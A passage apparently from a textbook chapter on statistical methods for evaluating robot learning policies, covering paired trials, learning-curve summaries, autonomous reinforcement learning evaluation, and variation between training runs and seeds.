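*Pairing* means running both policies from the same starting arrangement and comparing the two results directly. *Blocking* extends this to groups of trials run under similar conditions, such as one morning's trials on one robot. Each policy runs equally often in every block, and the analysis compares policies only within blocks. Anything that raises or lowers both policies' scores by the same amount then cancels out.

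The effect of pairing on precision can be calculated. If A and B are the scores of two policies in a pair of trials, each either 1 or 0, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is zero if the starts are drawn separately for each policy, and positive if the policies share their starts and tend to fail on the same ones. A single trial with success rate p has variance p(1 − p). For the shirt-folding policies this is 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 0.20 and 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, so the variance of the difference without pairing is 0.36.

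To find the covariance, one averages the product of the two success rates over the five arrangements and subtracts the product of the overall rates. If each policy's failures were split evenly between arrangements 3 and 4, this gives

Cov(A, B) = (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.5) / 5 − 0.72 × 0.80 = 0.084

Pairing therefore lowers the variance from 0.36 to about 0.19, so reaching the same precision takes a little over half as many trials. With 25 trials per policy, the standard error of the difference falls from 12 percentage points to about 9. The measured difference was 8 points, so even a paired comparison would not show that B is better.

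Pairing helps less when the policies tend to fail on different starts. In the energy-bar comparison, both policies failed twice on one of the ten starts. But A also failed twice on a start where B succeeded twice, and B failed twice on another where A succeeded twice. The same calculation gives a reduction from 0.44 to 0.35, about a fifth.

### Trials lost to hardware faults

When a robot breaks down, RoboChallenge cancels the evaluation in progress and resumes it after the repair. Researchers should write a rule for such cases before the first trial, because they may otherwise be tempted to blame the hardware when the policy they favour fails.

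Suppose two policies each succeed in 12 of 20 trials, and the robot's protective stop ended four of policy B's failed trials. Excluding those four trials raises B's success rate from 60% to 75%. As with Matarić's discarded runs, this overstates B's performance if B's own collisions caused the stops.

A reasonable rule would void a trial for faults that the policy could not have caused, such as a lost camera signal. Somebody who does not know which policy was running should decide whether to void the trial. Repeating both trials in the pair is safer than repeating only the voided one, since the repair may have changed the robot. The published results should include the number of voided trials for each policy.

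### The large behavior model study

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) combined most of these methods at the Toyota Research Institute. A *large behavior model* is a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. Theirs learned from about 1,700 hours of robot data, including more than 500 tasks recorded at the institute. They wanted to know whether this broad training, called pretraining, helps a robot with a particular task.

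The comparison covered three kinds of policy with the same network design. The single-task policy learned from scratch, using only demonstrations of its task. The pretrained policy had no further training. The fine-tuned policy started from the pretrained one and then trained on the demonstrations of the single task.

A pair of real robot arms carried out eight tasks at a table. Three were short tasks from the pretraining data: putting a kiwi in the centre of the table, turning a mug right side up and pushing a coaster to a mug. The other five were new and longer, such as setting a breakfast table, installing a bicycle rotor and cutting an apple into slices, which took up to three minutes. The simulation included 16 tasks from the pretraining data and 8 new ones. For the new tasks, the study compared only the fine-tuned and single-task policies.

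The team ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on hardware (1,800 trials in total) and 200 times in simulation (over 47,000 in total). In some tests, they deliberately changed the objects, the robot station or the simulated scene. They aimed for tasks with success rates of around 50%, because a task that every policy completes, or that none can, does not show which policy is better.

Evaluators ran the hardware trials in bundles, each with one starting arrangement and one trial of each policy, in random order. Before each trial, the evaluator used an overlay to reset the scene, without knowing which policy came next. For the kiwi task, the evaluator took a new fruit from a bin for each bundle. Tall objects looked distorted in the overlays, and evaluators still sometimes misplaced an object, left one out or used a similar but wrong one.

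The rule for ending a trial greatly affected the measured success rates. On hardware, the evaluator ended a trial when the robot succeeded, behaved dangerously or stopped making progress, while the simulator ended every trial at a fixed time. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the hardware recordings of the mug task, the fine-tuned policy's success rate fell from 88% to 50% and the single-task policy's from 84% to 46%. A time limit is therefore part of the test conditions and should be the same for every policy.

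Other staff checked the scores of about 27% of nearly 2,700 hardware trials, some of them from earlier rounds of testing. In 2.3% of the trials they checked, they disagreed with the evaluators about whether the robot had succeeded.

The team compared success rates with a sequential test, which lets the analyst check the result after every trial without raising the error rate. They limited the chance of a false positive to 5% for each task, and used stricter individual tests when they compared more than two policies. For progress scores they used Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) later used data from the study to test a newer comparison method in *Beyond Binary Success*.

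The table gives the number of tasks on which the fine-tuned policy had a significantly higher success rate than the single-task policy.

| Tasks | Hardware, normal conditions | Simulation, normal conditions | Simulation, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data | 2 of 3 | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| New, short | not tested | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New, long | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

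The fine-tuned policies were also significantly better when the team combined the results for the tasks in each group. But on many single tasks, even 50 or 200 trials were not enough to tell the policies apart. Progress scores were more informative than success rates on the long hardware tasks, where the fine-tuned policy was better on four of five. When setting the breakfast table, a policy fine-tuned on 15% of the task's demonstrations made more progress than a single-task policy trained on all of them.

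Some results favored the single-task policies. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy did worse overall than the single-task policies on hardware under normal conditions. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy did worse than the single-task one because the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials. The team did not adjust for the number of tasks, so a few of the results for individual tasks may be false positives.

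The study gives good evidence that these fine-tuned policies were better on average than these single-task policies. The evidence about the learning methods is weaker because the analysis does not account for variation between training runs. After the evaluation, the team also found a programming error that had wrongly scaled some of the pretraining data, a mistake that careful testing could not correct. They repeated only a smaller set of tests, in simulation. The corrected pretrained policy did about as well as the original under normal conditions and better under changed ones, so the error probably did not create the advantage of pretraining.

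### What control costs

Barreiros and colleagues report that matching the starting arrangements made each trial slower. Interleaving also adds time because the old policy has to be run again whenever a new one is tested, although Bose and Kuang point out that several new policies can share one set of baseline trials.

A more serious drawback is that a tightly controlled test covers few conditions. Results from five arrangements of a shirt on one table apply to those arrangements and that table. Developers might also tune their policies to a fixed set of starting conditions, though RoboChallenge has not observed this.

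RoboChallenge doesn't control lighting or small camera movements, because its organisers believe a good policy should cope with them. To support this, they altered the images from one moment of a typical run and found that the policies' planned movements hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because small errors can build up over a whole trial, and the eight failures at shirt folding show that an unnoticed change can have a large effect.

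*RoboColosseum* (2026) runs its tests at many sites to cover more varied conditions. It acknowledges that tasks meant to be identical then differ from site to site in object placement, cameras and lighting, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference in results comes from the policy.

Blocking removes much of this conflict, because conditions need to be equal only within a block. Researchers could take a robot to twenty kitchens and run both policies in each, from the same start and in random order. The difficulty of each kitchen would largely cancel out of the comparison, while the average would cover twenty kitchens instead of one. The result would probably be less precise than one from the same number of trials in a single laboratory, because one policy's advantage may vary from kitchen to kitchen. But trials in a single laboratory would give little idea of how large that variation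 is.

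## Drawing and summarising a learning curve

The Toyota team tested policies that had finished learning. A robot that is still learning may perform differently an hour later, so one success rate describes it only at the time of the test. A learning curve can show how quickly a robot learned, whether it got worse along the way and whether it was still improving when training stopped. A researcher drawing one has to choose the horizontal axis, when to test the robot and which behaviour to score, and these choices can change which learning method looks better.

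### Choosing the horizontal axis

Most of the curves discussed here come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a robot tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. Researchers usually call a training attempt an *episode*. They can measure the robot's experience in control steps, episodes, hours or demonstrations.

Episodes are easier to count than control steps, each of which is one command to the motors, but episodes vary in length. They often get shorter as a robot learns to finish sooner, so a late episode may contain less experience than an early one. Their length also differs between robots. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), policies trained in simulation continued learning on three physical robots, and 5,000 steps made up 20 episodes on a robot arm but only five on a four-legged robot.

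Hours matter most to whoever pays for the robot and its operator, because they include resetting the scene and waiting for the computer. In simulation, As and colleagues found that updating the neural network more often per step let a robot learn from fewer steps but made training take longer. Such a method can look better than its rivals when plotted against steps but worse when plotted against hours. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training*, gave every method the same time on each task, counting both movement and computation. They also adapted a rival method so that the robot kept working while the computer learned, which kept idle time out of the comparison.

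If a robot learns only from demonstrations, the horizontal axis usually shows the number of demonstrations it received. Each point then comes from a separate training run, whereas the points on a curve plotted against hours usually come from a single run.

A report should also state what data or human help the robot had before the zero on the axis. In experiments by As and colleagues, some training runs reused data from up to three earlier runs. Learning was faster in the later runs, but a curve that starts each of them at zero leaves out the earlier experience. Starting at zero also leaves out demonstrations and other human help given before the curve begins.

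### Scoring the learner or a frozen copy

The measurement that takes the least extra work uses the episodes from which the robot is learning, so training does not have to stop. But the policy changes during those episodes, so the average score does not measure the performance of any single policy. Many methods also add random noise to the robot's actions to make it try new things, which may lower its score.

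Human help can raise a robot's success rate during training, because in many recent experiments an operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the episode then ends in success. *HiFun* (2026), a study of robot hands that learn with such corrections, therefore plots how often the operator intervened and how long each attempt took. Within an hour, its method's intervention rate fell towards zero on all six tasks, while the comparison method's rate stayed high. A plot of success during training would have hidden much of this difference.

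The alternative is to save a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*, and test it without further learning, added noise or human help. This shows what the robot can do by itself, but it takes extra robot time. Ten trials at each of 25 checkpoints add up to 250, which is as many trials as some experiments have training episodes. Yang and colleagues compromised. They plotted success and interventions during training, then tested only the initial and final policies, in 20 trials per task.

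Infrequent testing saves time but can miss a collapse in performance. As and colleagues found that performance could fall steeply when a policy trained in simulation began to learn on a physical robot. The robot's estimates of which actions were valuable were wrong for real conditions, and learning from them led it into less familiar situations, where the estimates were even worse. Tests only at the start and end would miss such a fall if the robot later recovered. Researchers should also fix the test times in advance, or they may be tempted to test when the robot seems to be doing well.

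### Five summaries of a curve

Let J(t) be the success rate of the frozen policy after t units of experience, and let training end at T. J* is the best performance possible on the task.

| Summary | Definition |
|---|---|
| Final performance | J(T) |
| Best checkpoint | the largest J(t) among the tested times |
| Time to a threshold p | the smallest t for which J(t) ≥ p |
| Area under the curve | (1/T) ∫ J(t) dt, from 0 to T |
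| Regret | ∫ [J* − J(t)] dt, from 0 to T |

Dividing the area by T turns it into the average performance over the whole of training. In practice, researchers join the tested points by straight lines and add up the areas of the strips between them:

area ≈ (1/T) Σ (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) · [J(tᵢ) + J(tᵢ₊₁)] / 2

Regret is the total performance lost compared with a perfect learner. It equals T × (J* − area), so it gives the same ranking as the area when two methods are trained for the same time.

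Suppose two methods have the following success rates at checkpoints every 50 episodes:

| Episodes | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10% | 50% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Method B | 10% | 15% | 25% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

After 300 episodes, B has the better final performance, 90% against 70%, and its best checkpoint is also better. A has the larger area under the curve, 0.61 against 0.52. With J* at 100%, A's regret is about 118 episodes and B's is 145. A reaches a 50% threshold after 50 episodes and B after 150, but only B reaches 80%, after 200 episodes.

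If training had stopped at 150 episodes, A would have been better by all of these measures. If training had continued with A steady at 70% and B at 90%, B's area under the curve would have exceeded A's after about 440 episodes. B is the better choice for somebody who trains a robot once and uses it for years, while A is better if the robot has to do useful work as it learns and will run for only 300 episodes.

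In real experiments, results also depend on when training stops. *Res-HIL* (2026) compared a method that learns corrections to an existing policy with HIL-SERL, an older method that learns from scratch with human help. After ten minutes of training, the newer method succeeded more often on all five tasks. HIL-SERL eventually reached comparable performance on two of them, inserting a peg and a vent, but never solved the two tasks with cables. The ten-minute result is good evidence that the newer method learns faster, but only the later test shows which tasks HIL-SERL fails to learn.

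Even when the stopping time is fixed, the same pair of curves can give very different measures of improvement. Gorski and Laird (2009), in *Evaluating Evaluations*, compared a simulated agent that had practised a similar task with one that had not. The area under the practised agent's curve was 22% larger, its regret was 83% smaller, and it needed on average 63% less training to reach a given level of performance. The 22% figure means little by itself because rewards in this task were mostly negative, so the ratio of areas depends on the constant that the researchers add to make them positive.

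Gorski and Laird note that researchers usually compare curves until both level off, but that it is hard to say exactly when this happens. Setting a time limit before training avoids the problem, though it may favour the method that learns faster at first.

### Noisy checkpoints and smoothed curves

Reporting the best checkpoint biases the result upward, even if the researchers are honest about each test. Suppose a robot has stopped improving and its last ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50%. The researchers test each one in ten trials and report the best result. On average, that result will be about 74%. With 50 trials per checkpoint, it would still be about 61%.

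Choosing a checkpoint from one set of trials and then measuring it in a new set prevents lucky results in the first set from inflating its score. Comparing methods by their best checkpoints is especially unfair if one method has more checkpoints, because that method has more chances of a lucky result.

The time to reach a threshold has the same weakness. A policy with a true success rate of 50% has about a 17% chance of succeeding in at least seven of ten trials. Over ten checkpoints, it has about an 85% chance of appearing to reach 70% at least once. MIT describes software for studying animal learning that uses a stricter definition, the first trial at which there is 95% certainty that the animal will do better than chance for the rest of the experiment. A robot experiment could replace chance with the required success rate. Because this definition depends on later results, researchers cannot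 use it to decide when to stop training.

Many researchers reduce noise by plotting a moving average. *HiFun* averages over 20 episodes, while *GRAFT* (2026), a study of robots that handle laboratory equipment, reports success over the last ten episodes of a 45-minute training run. If a robot goes from always failing to always succeeding at episode 100, a 20-episode average rises gradually until episode 120. If an otherwise perfect robot fails five times in a row, the average falls only to 75%. Neighbouring points share 19 of their 20 episodes, so the line can look smooth even when the estimate is imprecise.

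Smoothing can also hide the effect of a pause. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* analyses 20 subjects over several training sessions. A moving average across the breaks between sessions gave a smooth S-shaped curve that concealed what had happened at the breaks. Robot researchers should mark where a session ended or somebody recalibrated a camera, and start a new average there.

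### When the average describes no robot

Suppose five robots learn the same task by the same method. Each switches suddenly from always failing to always succeeding, one at episode 20 and the others at 40, 60, 80 and 100. The curve of their average success rate climbs steadily from 0% to 100%. At episode 50 the average is 40%, but no robot succeeds in 40% of its attempts, because two already succeed every time and the other three still fail every time.

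The difference matters to an engineer who needs a working robot at episode 50. The engineer could test all five and use either of the two that have learned the task, whereas if every robot had a success rate of 40%, none would be good enough.

Psychologists met this problem long before roboticists did. As *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts, William Estes warned in 1956 that infinitely many different individual curves could produce the same average. He concluded that averaged data generally cannot show the form of individual learning. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined individual animals in 2004 and found that many went abruptly from untrained to well-trained behaviour. According to the review *Slow or sudden*, group averages had hidden both this abrupt change and the differences between animals.

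Individual learning can also be gradual. The psychologist Harris fitted curves to the responses of individual rats, as Gallistel and colleagues had suggested. The rats often started to respond late, but their response rates then rose relatively gradually. A smooth average can come from sudden learning, gradual learning or a mixture of the two, and the only way to tell which is to look at the individual curves.

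Plotting each training run as a thin line behind the average shows when each robot improved, whether it later got worse and whether any run failed completely. In one study, As and colleagues plotted the mean and standard error of three runs. If the mean in such a plot falls by a third, one robot may have collapsed while two did well, or all three may have become somewhat worse. A wide error band would suggest that one collapsed, but three thin lines would show it directly. With many runs the lines become hard to read, and separate small plots work better.

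### Learning that does not stop

A robot that tidies a house may keep learning for as long as it works there. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) proposed two ways to evaluate such a robot. They also proposed EARL, a set of simulated tasks on which to use both methods.

*Deployed evaluation* measures how well the robot would do if it stopped learning and put its current policy to use. At regular intervals, the evaluator tests a frozen copy of the policy from set starting states. In EARL this happens every 10,000 steps, with ten trials each time. If πₜ is the policy at step t and π* the best possible one, the score to minimise is

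D = Σ [J(π*) − J(πₜ)], summed over the steps of training

This is the regret defined above, with a sum in place of the integral. *Continuing evaluation* instead averages the reward rₜ that the robot actually collects while it learns:

C = lim (1/h) E[Σ rₜ], summed from t = 0 to h, as h → ∞

E means the average over repeated runs. Real experiments end, so Sharma and colleagues used the average reward up to the end of training.

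The two evaluations can give opposite rankings. In one EARL task, a gripper has to move a mug to a marked place on a table and receives reward whenever the mug is there. The results table gives averages over five training runs.

| Method | How it practises | Final policy, deployed (maximum 1) | Average reward per step while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Pursues the goal only | 0.32 | 0.012 |
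| FBRL | Also learns to return to the start | 0.94 | 0.005 |
| R3L | Also seeks unfamiliar states | 0.96 | 0.001 |
| VaPRL | Works through a series of practice goals | 0.98 | 0.009 |

The ordinary method produced by far the worst policy but collected the most reward. Under this method, the robot gained nothing by moving the mug away once it was in the right place, so it got little practice at bringing it there. Under the other methods, the robot gave up reward to practise. The ordinary method's lead in reward over VaPRL is within the variation between runs, but its lead over R3L is fairly clear.

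Deployed evaluation suits a robot that trains in a laboratory and then goes to a customer. If the robot learns in the customer's home, continuing evaluation is more suitable, because the task is left undone while the robot practises.

Most experiments avoid this conflict by using *resets*. After each episode, a person or a machine puts the robot and objects back in a starting state, so the robot never has to learn to undo its work. Simulated tasks typically reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, but EARL resets only every 100,000 to 400,000. On a peg-insertion task, reinforcement learning succeeded every time with frequent resets, while none of the methods in the table succeeded more than 2% of the time without them.

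Sharma and colleagues also varied the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps for a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish. Both learned worse as resets became rarer. A small change to the learning calculation solved the problem for the cheetah, which only has to keep running. It did not help the fish, which has to reach a target and then move away before it can practise again.

Resets can also make a policy look more capable than it is. When the researchers started the mug task from positions all over the table, the score of the policy trained with frequent resets fell by 37%, while VaPRL's fell by 2% and FBRL's by 14%. Those two had been trained on a wider range of situations because the researchers had not kept returning the mug to its starting position.

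*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that EARL still contains some resets and so leaves open how robots would learn without any. A physical robot may also push an object out of reach and be unable to retrieve it, however long it practises. Researchers should therefore publish the number of resets alongside the curve, including any that a person made during an episode.

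### Failures along the way

A method that learns in few trials is useless on a real robot if the early trials crash the robot into walls and break it, as Cohn observed in *Robot Learning*, a report on a 1993 workshop. Final performance does not reflect such failures. The area under the curve includes them, but it weights all failures equally, whether the robot drops a sponge or breaks an arm.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, counted failures that required a person to step in, such as a fragile object hitting a wall or a ball rolling out of bounds. Their method predicts such failures and switches to a second policy meant to avoid them. On three tasks with a physical robot arm, it had 73% fewer failures during training, on average, than an existing method. On the task with the fragile object, the two methods still ended with almost the same average reward, 364 for the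 new method and 369 for the existing one. The final rewards alone would therefore not show that the new method caused fewer failures.

The 73% figure needs careful interpretation. On the physical robot, Li and colleagues counted individual moments of failure, so one long failure could count several times, whereas in simulation they counted episodes that contained a failure. They also steered the robot into failures on purpose to prepare their method before the 50 training episodes began. If those failures did any harm, they belong in the total as well.

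A simple way to show failures is to plot their cumulative number below the learning curve, on the same horizontal axis, with serious damage marked separately. The number of human interventions should appear there too, because a watchful operator can prevent most accidents and make an unsafe method look safe. If a robot breaks and its run ends early, leaving that run out of the average can bias the curve, as with Matarić's discarded runs.

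### A learning curve from a physical robot

Gao, Nong and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothRL*, trained a two-armed robot to toss objects into a bin, cap a pen and cut open a taped box. Its base policy, trained on demonstrations, stayed fixed while a small additional network learned to correct the robot's movements. Gao and colleagues tested the base policy and three later checkpoints once each from every starting arrangement in a fixed set. The table gives the number of successful trials.

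| Training episodes | Tossing (of 18) | Pen capping (of 12) | Box opening (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 150 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| 200 | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| 250 | 17 | 10 | 9 |

Testing frozen checkpoints was essential here because the operator intervened during training as needed to keep successes and failures roughly balanced. The success rate during training would therefore have reflected the operator's choices more than the robot's progress.

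For box opening, Gao and colleagues report a temporary fall in the success rate from 30% to 20%, which they attribute to exploration. But this is a difference of only one success in ten trials, and the same policy tested twice would often vary by as much. The final improvement, from 3 successes in ten to 9, is much more convincing. If the base policy and the last checkpoint were equally good, a gap that large would arise only about one time in fifty.

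Nearly all of this improvement came in the last 50 episodes. The area under the curve is 0.34, hardly more than the 0.30 the base policy would have scored without learning. If training had stopped at 200 episodes, the result would have been an unremarkable rise from 30% to 40%. Training ended at 250 episodes, so it is unknown whether the robot would have stayed at 90%, improved further or fallen back. The area is also uncertain, because the robot was not tested between episodes 0 and 150 and the straight line drawn there is a guess.

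The horizontal axis leaves out a lot of work. The base policy had already learned from 1,500 demonstrations each for box opening and pen capping, and 500 for tossing, and the scene had to be reset after every episode. The 250 episodes apparently include 50 in which the base policy only collected data. The tests used the same starting arrangements as training, so they measure how well the robot mastered those arrangements, not how it would do with a box in a new position.

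Each curve comes from a single training run, as Gao and colleagues state. The large gains on all three tasks make it unlikely that luck alone produced the improvement, but another run might improve much earlier or later. The curves also do not show which part of the method was responsible. Santamaria and Ram, in *Systematic Evaluation of Design Decisions in CBR Systems*, made this objection to performance curves in general after studying a navigation system that learned from experience. The new element in *SmoothRL* is a way of learning only from the commands the robot actually carries out, when newer commands replace some of the planned ones. Measuring its contribution would require training the same robot several times without it and comparing the curves.

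## Variation between training runs

*SmoothRL* reports results from one training run per task. Researchers need to know how much a learning method's runs differ to judge the method from such results.

### Why runs differ

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a learning algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each robot or program trained with it to an individual rat. Individuals differ by nature, which in a neural network is the random numbers from which training starts, and by nurture, which is the data the learner happens to see. A robot that happens to find a reward in its first minutes will practise near it and collect different data from one that does not, so early luck can have lasting effects.

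A robot that learns only from demonstrations does not explore, and every run can use the same recordings. Runs still differ because the training program shuffles the recordings and often adds random noise.

Hardware timing can also make runs differ. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences can grow during training until two runs with the same seed produce different policies. Some software prevents this. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs of a simulated hovering task with the same seed produced identical policies. With five different seeds, the standard deviation of the final score was 7% of its mean. Exact repetition helps a programmer find errors, but five identical runs give no more evidence about a method than one.

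### The variance of an estimated success rate

Suppose a learning method produces policies whose true success rates p vary from run to run, with mean μ and variance σ². To estimate μ, an evaluator trains R policies, tests each in n trials and averages the results.

The measured success rate of one policy varies around its true rate p with variance p(1 − p)/n. Averaged over all the policies that the method might produce, p(1 − p) equals

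w = μ(1 − μ) − σ²

One run's measured success rate therefore has variance σ² + w/n around μ. Averaging R independent runs divides this by R:

Var = σ²/R + w/(Rn)

The first term comes from variation between runs, and the second from variation within runs. Running more tests of the same policies reduces only the second term. In the table, the assumed mean success rate is 0.7 and the assumed between-run standard deviation is 0.10, so w = 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20.

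| Design | Between-run part | Within-run part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 50 trials | 0.0100 | 0.0040 | 0.12 |
| 5 runs, 10 trials each | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 0.08 |
| 1 run, 1,000 trials | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

Fifty trials spread over five runs give a more precise estimate of the method than a thousand trials of one policy.

More trials can make a false conclusion about methods more likely. Suppose two methods are equally good, with the values above, and a researcher trains each once. She compares the two policies with an ordinary test that has a 5% false-positive rate. She will find a significant difference about 28% of the time with 50 trials per policy, and about 78% of the time with 1,000. The test is usually right about the policies, which do differ. The error is to treat the result as evidence about the methods. She cannot show that one method is better from a single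 policy of each, however many trials she runs.

Training also takes time, so the best balance between training runs and trials depends on how long each takes. If one training run takes as long as c trials, testing each policy about √(cw/σ²) times reaches a given precision in the least total time. With the values above, that is 20 trials per policy if a run takes as long as 20 trials, and 100 if it takes as long as 500.

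### Early evidence from simulation

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averaged curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test comparing them over the whole of training gave p = 0.0016.

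Ten runs of one algorithm can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. Some of those splits will look extreme, but a single split can't show how often this happens. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test found a false difference slightly more than 5% of the time. A test based on the bootstrap, a resampling method described below, did so about 10% of the time.

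A comparison of only a few runs can also miss a real difference. In the same paper, two variants of an algorithm averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points over five runs each, with p = 0.1. The chance of missing a true difference of that size with five runs was 51%. With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and p fell to 0.0037.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) calculates *power*, the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. The table gives the results for Welch's t-test when scores are normally distributed. The columns give the true difference between the methods, in standard deviations of a single run's score.

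| Runs per method | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1 | Difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | over 99% |

In the worked example above, the result of one run tested ten times has a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. A comparison with five runs per method would therefore detect a true difference of 17 points only about a quarter of the time. Colas and his co-authors also ran two popular algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah. SAC was better by 0.93 standard deviations, a difference that five runs each would probably have missed.

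Repeated runs of one implementation do not show how much results depend on the code. When Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of the same algorithm with the same settings, average scores on HalfCheetah were 1,939, 834 and 205. Differences in the code, which published descriptions often left out, affected scores more than most changes of random seed did.

### Choosing which runs to report

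Averaging only the best runs was not uncommon in the papers Henderson and colleagues examined. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) noted that several known codebases included a search for the best seed.

If the runs' success rates follow a normal distribution with a true mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best three of ten runs average about 81%. A rival method with the same mean, averaged over all its runs, would appear 11 points worse. *Let's Play Again* (2019) treats the choice of seeds as a problem of multiple comparisons. Researchers can create this problem without knowing it, for example by restarting a run that looks bad after an hour and never counting it.

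A training run's failure is not enough reason to exclude it from the results. Patterson and colleagues point out that researchers commonly exclude rats that perform poorly in a maze, because geneticists have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. There is no comparable knowledge about failed training runs to justify excluding them.

Choosing among training runs is legitimate if it is part of the method, since an engineer needs only one good policy. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some simulated runs learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which rarely works on a physical robot. The researchers therefore trained several policies, added noise to their actions in simulation and kept the one that succeeded most often. A fair comparison would give the rival method the same number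 of runs and the same selection rule. Estimating the reliability of the whole procedure would require repeating it, including the selection.

### Summaries for a handful of runs

Many benchmarks contain dozens of tasks, but each task is run only a few times. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied a benchmark of 26 Atari video games, on which most published results came from three or five runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times each, then drew small sets of those runs to see how much the published summaries could vary. The usual summary, the median score across games, was reliable only with about 50 to 100 runs. The algorithm DER was perhaps better than its rival OTR, despite having a lower published score.

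The paper proposed four tools for researchers who can afford only a few runs. Suppose a laboratory trains a robot arm separately on four tasks, three times each, and measures these success rates:

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Stacking | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Pouring | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Inserting | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The *interquartile mean* pools all twelve scores, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Here the lowest three scores all come from inserting and the highest three from lifting. The other six average 0.55, compared with 0.525 for all twelve. Trimming makes sense for Atari, where one algorithm's score on a single game was over 50 times the human level and dominated the mean. Success rates cannot exceed 1, so the argument for trimming them is weaker. Trimming also hides the robot's failure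 at inserting here.

The *stratified bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty of a summary such as the interquartile mean. For each task, a program draws three scores at random from the three measured ones and may draw the same score more than once. The scores drawn for pouring might be 0.15, 0.15 and 0.55. The program calculates the interquartile mean of the twelve scores drawn across the four tasks and repeats the process thousands of times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

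With only three runs of one task, bootstrap intervals are far too narrow. Scores are drawn with replacement, so the chance of drawing the lowest score three times is 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval for the average runs from the lowest score to the highest, which for pouring would be 0.15 to 0.55. If the runs' scores are distributed symmetrically, the true mean lies outside this range a quarter of the time, so a nominal 95% interval contains it only 75% of the time.

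Pooling many tasks helps, but Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were still too narrow with three runs, though about right with ten. For a single task, the 10% false-positive rate in the 2018 experiment suggests that even five runs are too few. If one generalist policy performs all the tasks, luck in a training run may affect every score from that run. The program that computes the intervals should then resample whole runs, and adding tasks no longer makes up for having few runs.

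The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an older interval, the mean plus or minus t·s/√R, where s is the standard deviation across the R runs. For a 95% interval, t is 4.30 with three runs, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten. For pouring, the interval is −0.14 to 0.94. A success rate cannot be negative, so the formula's assumption of a normal distribution fails here, but the interval's width better reflects the uncertainty that remains after only three runs.

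Even this interval can be too narrow when runs give similar results by chance. *CRAX* (2026), which presents eight simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, compared results from 3 and 20 runs. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 runs because the first three had happened to give similar results. On most tasks, runs after the fifth added little precision.

A *performance profile* shows the whole set of scores. For every threshold τ it plots the share of runs that scored higher:

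F(τ) = (number of runs scoring above τ) / (number of tasks × runs per task)

In the example, 7 of the 12 runs score above 0.5, so F(0.5) = 58%, and 3 score above 0.8, so F(0.8) = 25%. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is better at every threshold. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the score required. With three runs on each of four tasks, a single run moves the curve by at most a twelfth, so small gaps between curves mean little.

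The *probability of improvement* estimates how likely a run of method X is to beat a run of method Y on the same task. Evaluators compare every run of X with every run of Y, count a tie as half a win, and average the results over tasks. If Y's stacking scores were 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, X would win six of the nine comparisons, or 67%. The measure ignores the size of the gain. It is also very noisy with three runs each: even if the methods are equal, one of them will win all nine comparisons 10% of the time. With five runs each, the chance that one wins all 25 comparisons is less than 1%.

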